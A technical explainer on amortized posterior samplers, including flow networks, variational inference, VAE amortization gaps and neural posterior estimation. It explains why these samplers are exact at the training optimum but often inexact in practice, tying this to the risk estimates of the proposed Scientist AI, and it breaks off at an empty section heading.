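# Amortized posterior samplers: exact at the training optimum, inexact in practice

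## What an amortized posterior sampler is, and when its training target is exact

An amortized posterior sampler is a neural network that draws explanations for a body of evidence in proportion to their posterior probability, which is their probability after using Bayes' rule to account for the evidence. Older algorithms work towards the posterior from scratch for every new question, often slowly. An amortized sampler does most of the computation once, during training, and then produces each draw in one quick pass.

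Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures its error. The designers choose a loss that is lowest only when the network samples from the true posterior. That point is the training optimum. Most runs end in partial convergence, where the loss is low but the network's distribution still differs from the posterior.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would estimate an action's risk by averaging over theories, weighted by their posterior probability. A theory that predicts harm would then still count when one that predicts no harm fits the evidence equally well. The prior and the data alone determine the target posterior, so the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on a training objective whose only minimum is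 that posterior.

### Bayes' rule over competing theories

Suppose that theories A, B and C compete to explain an experimental result. Before the experiment a scientist gives them prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each theory also has a likelihood, the probability of the observed result if that theory is true; let these be 0.03, 0.01 and 0.002. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total over all theories:

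posterior of x = (prior of x × likelihood of x) / (sum of prior × likelihood over every theory)

The three products are 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. A common factor cancels in the division, so we can use 6, 3 and 1 instead. These add up to 10, so the posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Theory C had the highest prior probability but has the lowest posterior probability, because it made the actual result so improbable.

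The weights 6, 3 and 1 form the unnormalized target. Dividing each weight by their sum, 10, gives the posterior probabilities. In work on flow networks, a family of samplers described below, the weight of an object x is called its reward, R(x).

A sampler that matches 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is exact relative to this prior and these likelihoods, but it can still be wrong about the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior itself can be mistaken when there are too few data, the prior is bad or the true explanation is missing from the candidates.

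With three theories, the total is quick to add up. In larger problems, the weight of any single theory is still easy to compute, but the total requires the weight of every theory. If each theory consists of 100 yes-or-no assumptions, there are about 10^30 theories, and a machine that scored a billion per second would need about forty trillion years to score them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives an everyday example, the probability that it is raining given that the grass is wet. The probability that the grass is wet given that it is raining is easy to compute, but the reverse requires summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of unstated circumstances. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe the total as "almost always intractable" in Bayesian statistics.

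We can calculate the ratio of two theories' probabilities without knowing the total that normalizes them. For example, we can find that theory A is twice as probable as theory B, and practical sampling methods use such ratios.

### Markov chains, and what amortization saves

The established method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. The algorithm starts at some theory, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects the change by comparing weights. In the simplest version, it always accepts a move to a theory with a higher weight, and accepts a move to one with a lower weight with probability equal to the ratio of the weights. For example, it accepts a proposed move from theory A to theory C one time in six, and always accepts a move from C to A. Because it uses only ratios of weights, it never needs their total. If the chain runs long enough, it spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time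 at the three theories.

How long an MCMC chain must run depends on the shape of the posterior. Good explanations often lie in separate regions of high probability, called modes, and a chain that moves by small changes has to pass through the poor explanations between them. Jain and colleagues explain that when the modes are small and far apart, the time a chain needs to visit them all can grow exponentially. MCMC is exact in the limit of an infinitely long run, but it has to start from scratch with every dataset. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a study of models of human decision-making, contrasts this with trained networks, which can be reused.

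Amortization is an accounting term for writing off an initial cost over time. The review *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) traces the idea in this field to Gershman and Goodman's 2014 work and describes it as moving computation from the time of use to an earlier training phase. For one statistical model in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), training took about 12 hours on a desktop graphics card. The trained network then produced a set of draws in about 4 seconds, while Stan, a standard MCMC program, took about 35 minutes. At those speeds, the network's total time, including training, drops below Stan's at around the twenty-first dataset. The two methods mostly agreed, though the network slightly underestimated two of the parameters.

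Training can also take longer than the MCMC it replaces. In a toy problem from *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies the method to network data, training took 38 minutes, while MCMC took 33 minutes for all 500 test graphs. Training would save no time for someone with only those 500 graphs, but it would for someone with a steady supply, because the trained network takes under a second per new graph. In *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) describe a NASA satellite that records about a million light spectra a day, each needing its own Bayesian calculation. Even at one second per spectrum, a single processor would need more than eleven days to process one day's data.

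These examples amortize over datasets: the network takes a dataset as input and returns a posterior for it. A sampler can also amortize over draws from one fixed posterior. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) presents flow networks this way, with a single trained pass replacing a long Markov chain. The paper notes that this moves the difficulty into training, which would be just as intractable if the modes shared no structure, because the network could not use the modes it had visited to find others.

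### Reverse KL and forward KL

Write π(x) for the posterior probability of theory x and p(x) for the probability that the sampler draws it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric, so it supplies two different losses:

reverse KL = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / π(x) ]

forward KL = Σ π(x) log [ π(x) / p(x) ]

The sums run over all theories, and the logarithms are natural. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's draws, while forward KL averages over draws from the true posterior. For a sampler that draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reverse KL is about 0.027 and the forward KL is about 0.029.

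Both are zero when p equals π, because every logarithm is then log 1, and both are positive otherwise. To see this for reverse KL, note that log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x), and summing over every theory the sampler can draw gives minus the reverse KL on the left. The right side is the sum of π(x) over those theories, which is at most 1, minus the sum of p(x), which is exactly 1, so it is at most 0. Reverse KL is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if π(x) = p(x) for every theory. The same argument with p and π exchanged covers forward KL.

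Neither formula is usable as it stands, because π contains the unknown total. For reverse KL the repair is simple. Replace π(x) by R(x) divided by the total, and the loss splits in two:

reverse KL = Σ p(x) [ log p(x) − log R(x) ] + log(total)

The last term does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it and minimize the rest, using draws from the sampler and the weight of each draw. The quantity it minimizes is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the usual objective in variational inference, which fits an approximate posterior by optimization.

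Minimizing the forward KL requires draws from the posterior that the network is supposed to learn, and simulation provides them. We draw a theory from the prior, then simulate a dataset as that theory would generate it. Given that dataset, the theory is an exact draw from the posterior. Training on many such pairs adjusts the network to give high probability to the true theory behind each dataset, by minimizing the average of −log p(theory | dataset). Apart from a constant, this average is the forward KL averaged over datasets. The method needs only a simulator and never evaluates a likelihood, which Zammit-Mangion and colleagues count as an advantage.

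When the average error over datasets is at its minimum, a good score on some datasets cannot offset a bad score on others. Each term in the average is at least zero, and a sufficiently flexible network can bring all of them to zero at once, so the lowest average has no error on any dataset that carries weight in the training mix.

### Flow networks and trajectory balance

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in steps. Its states are partly built objects, starting from an empty state s0, and each action adds a piece. A terminal state is a finished object x, such as a complete causal theory, and a trajectory is a path from s0 to a terminal state. The forward policy, P_F, gives the probability of each possible next step, and the backward policy, P_B, gives the probability of each possible previous state. Only finished objects receive a reward, R(x).

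The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through pipes. A total flow Z enters at s0 and divides at each state according to the forward policy. If the flow reaching each finished object x equals its reward R(x), a drop ends at x with probability R(x)/Z. When the reward is the prior times the likelihood, this is the posterior probability of x.

Checking the arrivals directly is hard, because many paths can lead to the same object. A theory with ten causal links, added in any order, has 3,628,800 paths leading to it, and p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, avoid the sum by comparing two quantities along one path at a time. For a path s0, s1, …, sn = x, their loss is

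L = ( log [ Z × P_F(s1|s0) × … × P_F(sn|sn−1) ] − log [ R(x) × P_B(s0|s1) × … × P_B(sn−1|sn) ] )²

The first bracket is the flow that the network sends forward along the path, and the second is the flow that the reward at the end would send back. The network learns Z along with its policies, so the total need not be known in advance. Older losses for flow networks impose the same kind of balance at each state (flow matching) or each step (detailed balance). *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies all of these losses by one half, which does not move the minimum.

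If only one path leads to each theory, the backward probabilities all equal 1 and the loss shrinks to the square of log [ Z p(x) / R(x) ]. For the sampler that draws 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with Z at its correct value of 10, the figures are:

| Theory | Reward R(x) | Posterior | Sampler p(x) | Z p(x) / R(x) | Squared log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7/6 | 0.024 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0.164 |
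| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The sampler is off by 0.1 on both A and B, but the loss for B is about seven times as large. This is because the loss depends on ratios, and 0.1 is a larger fraction of 0.3 than of 0.6.

Now let many paths lead to each theory, and suppose that the loss is zero on every one of them. Then along each path that ends at x,

Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of backward probabilities)

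Add up both sides over all the paths to x. On the left, the forward products sum to p(x), the total chance of finishing at x, which gives Z p(x). On the right, the backward products sum to 1, because someone who starts at x and follows the backward policy must return to s0 by one path or another. What remains is

Z p(x) = R(x)

This holds for every x. Since the probabilities p(x) add up to 1, summing over all x shows that Z is the total reward, so p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the posterior. The proof, from *Trajectory balance*, holds however the backward policy divides the flow. Suppose theory A consists of two assumptions that the network can add in either order. Its probability of 0.6 must then be divided into forward path probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3 if the backward policy splits the flow evenly, or 0.54 and 0.06 if it splits the flow nine to one.

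A sampler can be trained on its own paths, which is called on-policy training, or on paths from any other source, which is called off-policy training. A common off-policy source is a flattened copy of the forward policy, which takes improbable steps more often. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proved that the average on-policy gradient of trajectory balance with respect to the forward policy's parameters is exactly twice the gradient of reverse KL between the forward and backward distributions over paths. Training a flow network only on its own paths is therefore much the same as ordinary variational inference. Its advantage over variational inference is that it can learn from off-policy paths without reweighting them, which would make gradients noisy when the source of the paths differs greatly from the sampler.

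### Three conditions for an exact sampler

The proofs above establish where the minimum lies. A trained network samples from the posterior only if it can represent the posterior, training covers every hypothesis, and the optimizer reaches the global minimum.

A policy network can fail to represent the target distribution even in quite small cases. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies flow networks that build graphs and choose each step with a graph neural network. The graph neural network computes a description of each node from its neighbours, and it can give identical descriptions to nodes that play different roles. The policy must then give the corresponding actions equal probability. If one action leads to a reward of 4 and the other to a reward of 8, the correct probabilities are one third and two thirds, but the network can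 only assign one half to each. In an experiment with target probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the standard network stayed at 0.5 and 0.5 throughout training, and more computing time would not have helped. A modified version that also uses the graph each action would produce learned the target.

When the network cannot represent the posterior, the choice of loss affects the result even at the training optimum. Minimizing reverse KL tends to give an approximation that is too narrow and may cover only one mode, as Zammit-Mangion and colleagues note, while minimizing forward KL tends to give one that is too wide.

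To see why coverage matters, suppose training visits theories A and B but never C. The loss is then zero whenever Z p(A) = 6 and Z p(B) = 3. The correct solution satisfies both equations, but so do Z = 9 with probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which never draws C, and Z = 15 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which draws C four times too often. All of these solutions make A twice as probable as B, and the measured loss is zero whether or not the probability of C is correct.

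The theorem in *Trajectory balance* excludes such cases by requiring a training policy with full support, meaning that every path has some chance of being sampled. A policy that reaches C only once in a billion paths still meets this requirement. But Whitammer and colleagues used at most a million paths for each of their grid experiments, and a run of that length would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching C at all.

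Samplers that amortize over datasets also need training data that covers those datasets. A network trained on experiments of one design learns incidental features of that design, such as the amount of data and the number of parameters, and so fails to generalize to other designs. *Divide-and-Conquer* treats this failure as a central weakness of the approach, since training a new network for each design would cancel the computational savings from amortization.

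Reaching the global minimum is the condition that most plainly fails in practice. With the ELBO, theory guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, a point that small adjustments cannot improve even if a better one exists elsewhere. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2025) proves convergence to the global optimum for a method based on forward KL, but only in an idealized limit where a fixed neural tangent kernel governs how the network changes during training. The proof does not cover finite networks with finite training budgets. Statisticians call the remaining error the amortization gap and attribute it to incomplete training, an inflexible network, or both. The Scientist AI proposal says its own trained network "will not be a global optimum".

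Hu and colleagues say that training usually ends with a small nonzero loss, or at a stationary point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. The sampler in the table has a small nonzero loss (its squared log-ratio averages about 0.05 over its own draws), and it draws theory B a third less often than it should.

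## Variational inference on a posterior with several peaks

In variational inference, the user picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to minimize reverse KL. The method comes from statistical physics and is much older than neural samplers, so statisticians know well that it tends to miss peaks and understate uncertainty. Flow networks can make the same errors, because training with trajectory balance on a network's own paths follows the gradient of a reverse KL.

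### Why the fit settles on one peak

Take a posterior over a single number with two equally heavy peaks, at −3 and 3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve cannot match this shape. It can sit on one peak or stretch over both, and the two divergences rank these options in opposite orders (figures in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms):

| Fitted bell curve | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
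|---|---|---|
| On the right-hand peak (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Stretched over both (mean 0, standard deviation 3.16) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Many draws from the stretched curve fall near 0, where the posterior density is 45 times lower than at the peaks, and each of them adds to the reverse KL. Draws from the narrow curve almost never fall in the valley or on the other peak. The narrow curve is twice as high as the posterior where its draws fall, so its reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69. Narrowing the central curve to its best width, a standard deviation of 2.74, still leaves a reverse KL of 0.84. The one-peaked fit therefore has the lowest reverse KL in this family, and a better optimizer would not find a better fit.

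Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, studied the same effect in two dimensions, with equal peaks at (−m, −m) and (m, m). They fitted a mean-field approximation, which treats the coordinates as independent. Such a fit can have two peaks in each coordinate, but then a quarter of its draws land near each of (−m, m) and (m, −m), where the posterior has almost no probability. At m = 3 the fit kept only one peak, and which one could depend on the starting point.

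Sheng and colleagues proved that every optimum has this fault once the peaks are far enough apart, whatever algorithm finds it. If the peaks do not overlap and each has independent coordinates, the optimum lies entirely on the heavier peak. When such peaks hold 51% and 49% of the probability, the fit puts all of its probability on the 51% peak. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the example's coordinates independent and lets the fit cover both peaks, but Sheng and colleagues developed this remedy only for posteriors with two components.

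### The price of a missing mode

Suppose a sampler matches the posterior except that it never draws one mode, whose posterior mass is e. Its probabilities must still add up to 1, so every other theory has p(x) = π(x)/(1 − e). The ratio p(x)/π(x) is then the same for everything the sampler draws, and

reverse KL = Σ p(x) ln [ 1/(1 − e) ] = −ln(1 − e)

In the three-theory example, a sampler that omits theory C, which has probability 0.1, has a reverse KL of 0.105 nats. Omitting a theory of probability 0.01 gives a reverse KL of 0.010 nats. The earlier sampler that drew A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 had a reverse KL of 0.027 nats, so by this measure it is worse than a sampler that omits a 1% theory. But if the omitted theory is the only one that predicts harm from some action, the sampler that omits it estimates the risk as zero instead of 0.01.

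The omission can't be detected from the training loss either, because the loss differs from reverse KL by the logarithm of the unknown total reward. With rewards of 6, 3 and 1, an exact sampler reaches a loss of −ln 10, or −2.303. A sampler that draws A and B in the correct ratio but never draws C reaches −ln 9, or −2.197. Someone who doesn't know that the total is 10 can't tell that a loss below −2.197 is possible.

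Forward KL contains the term π(x) log [π(x)/p(x)], which is infinite when p(x) is zero and π(x) is not. But neural networks seldom assign a theory a probability of exactly zero, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of π(x)/p(x). The last column below shows the forward KL when the sampler produces the neglected mode once in a million draws and is otherwise correct.

| Posterior mass of the mode | Reverse KL, never drawn | Forward KL, never drawn | Forward KL, drawn once in a million |
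|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | infinite | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.082 |

For the 1% theory, forward KL is about eight times as large as reverse KL but still a small number.

Reverse KL can be the better choice when only predictions matter. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks with both losses. On nonlinear regression with 25 input features, a transformer with a flexible output family had a prediction error of about 103 under reverse KL and 539 under forward KL, compared with 98 for a standard MCMC method. This is likely because parameter settings at different peaks can give the same predictions. A fit to one peak then loses little accuracy, while a fit spread over all of them includes poor settings from the regions between peaks. When the peaks correspond to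 different predictions, as with theories that predict harm and theories that do not, keeping only one peak gives the wrong answer.

### Understated variance

A posterior with a single peak can also cause trouble. Let two unknown quantities have a Gaussian posterior in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The fit uses two independent Gaussians, each with variance v. Up to a constant,

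reverse KL = v/(1 − ρ²) − ln v

The derivative is zero at v = 1 − ρ². This is the variance of one quantity when the other is known, and it is smaller than the true variance whenever the two are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the fitted variance is 0.19 instead of 1. A 95% interval from the fit then contains only about 61% of the posterior probability.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that the shrinkage occurs for Gaussian posteriors of any dimension. They also showed that if every pair of variables has the same correlation ρ, the loss, reverse KL, falls towards zero per variable as the number of variables grows, yet each fitted variance tends to 1 − ρ times the true one. With a correlation of 0.9 and many variables, each fitted variance would be about a tenth of the true one even though the loss per variable was close to zero. On non-Gaussian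 posteriors, the fits understated variance on average, but not for every variable.

In the Gaussian case, forward KL gets the individual variances right, but the fit covers too large a region because it ignores the correlation. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that an approximation with independent factors can match at most one of the individual variances, the precisions (the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix), and the overall volume of the distribution, whichever loss is used. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026), a study of deep Gaussian processes, still describes lost modes and underestimated variance as known problems of variational inference.

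### Families that can represent every peak

One remedy is to use a richer family of distributions, such as normalizing flows. A normalizing flow passes random noise through a series of invertible neural network layers and can produce distributions with several peaks. If the family contains the posterior, the distribution that minimizes reverse KL is again the exact posterior.

Training may not reach the optimum. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, trained a normalizing flow on a target with two Gaussian peaks in a plane, with weights of one third and two thirds. The flow found both peaks when each lay 2.5 units from the centre. At 3.1 units, the draws began to form two clouds, but only one remained. The same happened when they fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, a family that contains the target exactly.

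They traced the failure to two mechanisms. In one, both components of the mixture drift to the same peak. In the other, one component settles on a peak while the other component's weight shrinks towards zero, so that it almost stops moving. At moderate distances the second component eventually recovers, but the delay grows roughly as the exponential of R², where R is the distance of each peak from the centre. A run that stops during the delay appears to have converged on a single peak. Restarting from other random values sometimes avoids the first mechanism, at least when there are not too many dimensions.

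Annealing is a more systematic remedy. The user first raises the posterior density to a power below 1, which fills in the valleys between peaks, and fits this flattened version. Training then slowly restores the power to 1. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, tested this on two peaks with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in 512 dimensions. Without annealing, a two-component mixture put both components on one peak, even when it started wide enough to cover both. With annealing, it found both peaks.

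The annealing schedule has to be slow enough. In 128 dimensions, with 200 runs for each setting, normalizing flows without annealing always collapsed. Starting from a flatter posterior helped only up to a point. Beyond that point, the power rose too fast because the training time was fixed, and collapse became more likely again. Fogliani and colleagues therefore advise lengthening the schedule whenever the starting posterior is flatter, since the user seldom knows how far apart the peaks are. They saw the same pattern with five peaks, but all their targets were mixtures of Gaussians.

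An approximation can avoid collapse without matching the posterior. In the main mixture experiments, the two components had fixed weights of 0.5 each, so even a successful run would draw from the lighter peak two and a half times too often. The trade-off between starting point and speed was similar when the weights could change. The test for the flows measured how widely the draws spread, which shows whether both peaks are present but not whether their proportions are right. Fogliani and colleagues suggest that diffusion samplers may resist collapse better, but they did not test any.

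### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

Each fit above approximates a single posterior. A variational autoencoder (VAE) amortizes this work across many posteriors. Its decoder turns a short list of hidden variables into an image or a text, and its encoder takes an image and returns an approximate posterior over the hidden variables behind it. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that using the encoder instead of a separate fit for each image may reduce accuracy.

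Let q be the encoder's distribution for one image and q* the best member of the family for that image. The reverse KL from q to the true posterior then splits into two parts:

KL(q, posterior) = KL(q*, posterior) + [ KL(q, posterior) − KL(q*, posterior) ]

The first part is the approximation gap, caused by a family that is too simple. The bracketed part is the amortization gap, caused by using one encoder for every image.

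Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both. They trained VAEs with 50 hidden variables on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. To find q*, they optimized the distribution separately for each image instead of using the encoder's output. They did this for 1,000 training images from each of the first two datasets and 100 from the third. They estimated the images' true log-probabilities with long annealed sampling runs. A check on simulated data indicated that these estimates were accurate to within 0.1 nats for the first two datasets and 1 nat for the photographs.

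| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent Gaussians | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flow-based | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent Gaussians | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flow-based | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | Independent Gaussians | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | Flow-based | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flow-based family cut the approximation gap by almost 90%, but the amortization gap was larger, and the total fell only from 52 to 44 nats. Missing a mode with 10% of the posterior mass adds 0.105 nats, less than a tenth of any gap in the table, so an encoder could drop such a mode without noticeably changing these totals.

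A VAE's approximation gap is smaller than it would be if the true posterior were fixed. The decoder trains alongside the encoder, and Cremer and colleagues found that it learns to make the true posterior easier for the chosen family to fit. On MNIST, the approximation gap was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder and 1.63 with four. When the prior and likelihood are given, the posterior is fixed, so training a sampler can't reduce the gap in this way.

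The split that Cremer and colleagues made eight years ago is still in use. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) cites it among the evidence that the amortization gap is often the larger of the two. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into separate features. There, a standard encoder can miss the best available description of an activation. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) divides the error further. Its amortization gap covers only the error that even the best possible encoder would make, and a separate optimization gap covers the error left by imperfect training. Cremer and colleagues' figures combine the two, so they do not show how much of the 37 nats further training could have removed.

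### Refining the fit for each input

A larger encoder is the simplest way to narrow the amortization gap. When Cremer and colleagues increased the hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, the gap for independent Gaussians on Fashion-MNIST training images fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. On new images, however, a larger encoder did worse than a flow-based one because it had overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposes limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason.

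Semi-amortized inference starts from the encoder's output and improves it separately for each input. In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018), the encoder proposes a mean and variance, and 10 or 20 gradient steps adjust them. Training also backpropagates through these steps, so the encoder learns to give starting points that the steps can refine well.

On synthetic data with a known decoder, the ordinary VAE's bound on the negative log-probability was 21.77 nats and the refined one 20.13, against an estimated true value of 19.63. Refinement closed about three quarters of the gap to the estimated true value. Optimizing from a random start for the same 20 steps gave 22.33, worse than the encoder alone. Gains on real data were smaller. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 62.5 to 60.4 on questions from Yahoo, and the bound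 for handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset fell from 90.43 to 90.05 nats.

Each training step takes more computation because it passes through the decoder several times. Kim and colleagues saw no further improvement from using more refinement steps at test time than in training, and their method leaves the approximation gap unchanged. It also does not reliably recover a lost peak, since every refinement step reduces the same reverse KL, starting from the encoder's output.

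Newer designs are meant to give the benefit without the extra steps. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, add a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input in one pass. This design narrowed the amortization gap on synthetic data and improved the bound on standard image datasets. They also proved that the best bound it can attain is never worse than the ordinary encoder's, but the proof does not cover a training run that stops before reaching the optimum.

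Sometimes a specific flaw in the architecture causes the gap. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies encoders that summarize n data points by averaging them, which discards information that the posterior variance depends on. The gap then shrinks as 1/n. If the encoder also averages products of features, it keeps that information, and the gap shrinks as 1/n².

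Any remaining gap also affects the model trained alongside the encoder. The convergence theorem in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* includes a residual error that grows with the square root of the combined amortization and optimization gaps, so halving that part of the error requires cutting the combined gap to a quarter.

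## Neural posterior estimation for scientific simulators

In many sciences, a theory is written as a simulator, a program that uses parameter values and some randomness to generate artificial data. An epidemic simulator, for example, takes an infection rate and a recovery rate and returns a map of who is ill. Its likelihood is intractable because computing it would require summing the probabilities of every course the epidemic could have taken to produce that map. Simulation-based inference estimates the posterior over the parameters using only runs of the simulator.

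Neural posterior estimation (NPE), the most direct neural method for inference with scientific simulators, trains an amortized sampler by minimizing the forward KL divergence, which averages over draws from the true posterior. At the training optimum, a sufficiently flexible network therefore captures every peak of the posterior. In practice, NPE fails because simulations are limited and real data can differ from simulated data.

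### Training on simulated pairs

NPE trains on simulated pairs, as forward KL requires. Each pair contains a parameter value θ drawn from the prior and a dataset x simulated from θ. Users often condense x into a few summary statistics first (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). The network, often a normalizing flow, outputs a density q(θ | x), and training minimizes the average of −log q(θ | x).

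To see why this loss keeps every peak, suppose that two separate regions of parameter values can explain a dataset x, and that the smaller region has posterior probability e. Among all simulated pairs with this x, a fraction e have their parameter in the smaller region. If the network gives that region a total probability s, the part of the loss that depends on s is

−e log s − (1 − e) log(1 − s)

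The derivative is zero only at s = e, so at the training optimum each peak has exactly its posterior share.

This argument requires an endless supply of pairs, but simulations can be slow. A thousand runs of one astronomy simulator discussed below took about 11 hours on a single processor core. When the data are continuous, each dataset is also paired with only one parameter value in training. A flexible network can keep lowering its training loss by concentrating probability ever more narrowly around that value, even though many other values could have produced the same data.

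In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap between two averages. The optimality argument concerns the average loss over every pair the simulator could produce, but training minimizes the average over the pairs it did produce. The minimum of the training average tends to be lower than the minimum of the full average, so a low training loss makes the network look better than it is.

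### The coverage test

A 90% credible region is the smallest set of parameter values to which the network assigns 90% probability. To test such regions, the user draws new parameters from the prior and simulates a dataset from each. The expected coverage is the fraction of datasets whose region contains the parameters that produced them.

Suppose that the 90% region contains the true parameter in 780 of 1,000 tests. The expected coverage is then 78%, so the regions are too narrow and the network is overconfident. Chance can't explain the shortfall of 120, since it typically moves the count by only about 10. A count of 950 would mean that the regions are too wide, or conservative.

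Simulation-based calibration is a more general test. For each simulated dataset, the user takes, say, 99 draws from the network and finds the rank of the true value among them. If the network is exact, all 100 possible ranks are equally likely. If it is overconfident, the true value comes first or last too often. Laplante and colleagues explain that expected coverage is the special case that ranks values by the network's density.

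Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran the coverage test on seven algorithms, which took months of computing time. Two of the algorithms, NPE and neural ratio estimation (NRE), are amortized. In NRE, a classifier learns to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones, and its output gives the factor by which the data raise or lower each parameter's prior probability. The other five estimate one posterior at a time. Three of these are sequential neural methods, which alternate between simulating and training so that later simulations concentrate on plausible parameters. The other two are forms of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which keeps the parameters whose simulated data resemble the real data.

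The seven benchmarks were an artificial problem and simulations of a queue, an epidemic, predators and prey, particle collisions, merging black holes, and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, and the credible regions from the 5% to the 95% level. Hermans and colleagues tested each amortized network on at least 5,000 datasets. They tested the other methods on only 300, because each test required a complete new run. The two astronomy problems required too much computation for these methods.

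Every algorithm produced credible regions that were too narrow on at least one benchmark. Hermans and colleagues reported coverage curves for each combination but no overall failure rate. Overconfidence was most pronounced with few simulations and in methods that estimate one posterior at a time, but running many simulations did not guarantee adequate coverage. They suggest that sequential methods can reinforce their own errors. If an early round wrongly rules out some parameters, later rounds don't simulate them, and the network's estimate becomes even more overconfident.

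The usual accuracy scores had not exposed the problem because they measure only distance from the true posterior. Hermans and colleagues showed that an overconfident approximation and a conservative one can have the same score. They argue that the overconfident one is much worse for a scientist trying to rule out parameter values, because it can exclude the true value. Their 2022 journal paper prompted a series of methods designed to be conservative.

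### What a passing average can hide

Expected coverage is an average over datasets, so errors on different datasets can cancel. Suppose half the datasets come from a precise instrument and half from a noisy one. The true posterior is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the precise data and 3 for the noisy data. A network that doesn't distinguish between the two instruments outputs a standard deviation of 2.34 for every dataset, so its 90% interval extends 3.85 on either side of the centre.

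| Dataset | True standard deviation | Reported standard deviation | Actual coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instrument | 1 | 2.34 | 99.99% |
| Noisy instrument | 3 | 2.34 | 80% |
| Average | | | 90% |

The network passes the coverage test at the 90% level, yet its 90% intervals miss the true value in one noisy dataset out of five. Testing at other levels would expose this network, because its 50% intervals contain the true value 64% of the time. But a network that always returns the prior passes at every level, because the test draws its parameters from the prior, so 90% of them fall in the prior's 90% region. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, and Laplante and colleagues both make this point. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much information the posterior adds to the prior, and mention local tests that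 estimate coverage for a particular dataset.

The test can also fail to detect a small missing peak. If a network omits a peak with 1% of the posterior mass on every dataset but is otherwise correct, its 90% regions contain the true parameters 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1% of the time. It takes about 4,400 test datasets for that shortfall to reach two standard errors. Testing 99.9% regions would take fewer datasets, because the true parameters would fall outside them in about 11 of every 1,000 tests instead of 1, but Hermans and colleagues did not test levels above 95%.

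### Real data from outside the simulator's range

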